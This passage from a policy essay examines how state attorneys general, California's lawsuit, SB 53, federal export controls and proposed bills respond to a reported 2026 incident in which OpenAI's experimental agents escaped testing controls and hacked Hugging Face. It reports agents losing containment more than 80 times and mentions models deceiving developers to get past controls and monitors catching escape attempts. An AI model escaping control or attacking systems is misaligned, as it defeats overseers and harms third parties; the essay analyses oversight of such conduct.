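State attorneys general have had more effect on OpenAI through laws and powers that are not specific to AI. OpenAI's board committee gets its power to halt releases from the conditions of the company's 2025 restructuring. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, signed a binding agreement requiring security commitments, including the committee's review of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites Politico.

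OpenAI can't escape this agreement as easily as a safety framework, because publishing a new version doesn't release it from a promise to the state. But the agreement guarantees a reviewer without guaranteeing any particular decision, and outsiders again have to persuade an official to act. A coalition that doubted OpenAI's independence could only write to Bonta and ask him to evaluate whether the company was keeping its commitments, as a press release from the Economic Security Project describes.

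The attack on Hugging Face brought a faster response. On August 3, fifteen other attorneys general wrote to Sam Altman that OpenAI might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. In the letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), they told the company to preserve eleven categories of evidence, including staff complaints and recommendations about safeguards for testing, and warned that a court could punish it for losing that evidence. They also asked OpenAI to stop internal tests that prompt models to carry out advanced attacks until it could show that it would run them responsibly. The letter was not a court order, but it went further than any reviewer's objection because its signers could sue.

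California Attorney General Bonta's office opened a formal investigation, demanded information under a subpoena, and sued in San Francisco on November 16. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that they had escaped. The two claims rest on the state's unfair competition law and the law of public nuisance, which deals with harm to a community. The state did not build its case on SB 53, although that law came into force before the attack.

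SB 53 fits the attack poorly. Its definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a realised catastrophe, and nobody died. The definition also includes a model that deceives its developer to get past controls, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The models were also being used inside OpenAI, and the company's legal framework covers internal use least. Under unfair competition law, the state can ask more simply whether OpenAI misled people about its safeguards. The assurance could have appeared in any document or blog post, so separating the voluntary framework from the legal one gives OpenAI little protection here. Unfair competition law also covers "unlawful" practices, so the state may be able to argue that a violation of SB 53 counts as one.

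OpenAI answered that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab has found. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the company also pointed to its stronger safeguards and its published reports on the incident. No court has ruled on the allegations.

California is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. According to the complaint, OpenAI reported losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 incidents once each against both named OpenAI entities, the penalties would total $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), though it might count the violations quite differently. The request for an injunction matters more, because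 a judge could order OpenAI to change how it tests models and enforce that order.

A lawsuit can also compel a company to disclose evidence. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports a complaint from Bonta's office that OpenAI hasn't answered detailed questions about the incidents. In court, the state can seek documents and testimony that METR would have to ask OpenAI to provide voluntarily.

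General laws are a poor guide for planning, though, because a developer can't look up how secure a test environment must be to avoid becoming a public nuisance, and another state may require something different. Florida has asked a court to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. These cases make OpenAI's decisions easier to challenge but not much easier to predict, at least until judges have explained what the old laws require of an AI company.

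### Federal power without published rules

The federal government has acted faster than the states and given less explanation for its actions. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict the transfer of sensitive technology abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on July 1. Later, OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October, Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* described the result as a licensing system in practice.

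Someone who had read all of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and SB 53 could not have foreseen the withdrawal. Federal policy wasn't much help either. An executive order that same month called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the testing framework.

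Without the criteria, a developer can't tell which test result would block a release, a customer can't judge whether a model might be withdrawn again, and the public can't tell whether officials are treating rival companies alike. Weber's rules were supposed to replace this kind of arbitrary authority, although the officials can impose a remedy, which METR and the Midas Project can't.

The government has some reason to keep its exact tests secret, because developers could train their models to pass published tests, and some test questions might help an attacker. But it could still publish the thresholds, the time limit for a decision and the procedure for an appeal, as well as a short explanation whenever it blocks a model.

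The White House has also asked companies to restrain themselves. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that the heads of several leading AI companies signed a statement of principles with President Trump at the end of September, voluntarily committing the companies to "robust internal controls". This leaves the companies to decide which controls are enough, since "robust" is no more specific than "appropriate".

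### What new laws and standards could change

Anthropic has been circulating a federal bill that would give the government a more limited power to block models. According to The Next Web's October article *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the government would have to show a court that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking it. Compared with the Commerce Department's action in June, the developer would have a judge apply a stated test. This could also make intervention too slow or too difficult, because the company may hold the strongest evidence of imminent danger. Outside evaluators would not need a licence, and safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one before Congress.

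The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. A broad override could replace the duty to comply with a published framework with a federal power that officials might rarely be able to use.

Dario Amodei's proposals from November go further. He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and a government power to block risky training. He also suggests that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This waiting period would be the easiest part to enforce, because an inspector could check two dates, and it would give evaluators time to object before the model began that work. The power to block training would be harder to enforce because it would first require a definition of "risky".

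An industry standards body could supply some of the missing definitions. SB 53 and the RAISE Act already require companies to explain how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices". If developers agreed on how to test for long-range autonomy, for example, OpenAI would have to explain how it approached that test, and a watchdog could compare its explanation with its rivals'. OpenAI could still reject the standard, because the laws require only a description. New York's new office might eventually ask for more detailed reports on such choices.

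Developers would also be writing the standard that officials use to judge them. To keep officials from showing the uncritical deference that Edelman found in the courts, the standard should specify how often a monitor must catch a model trying to escape, and allow someone outside the company to run the test.
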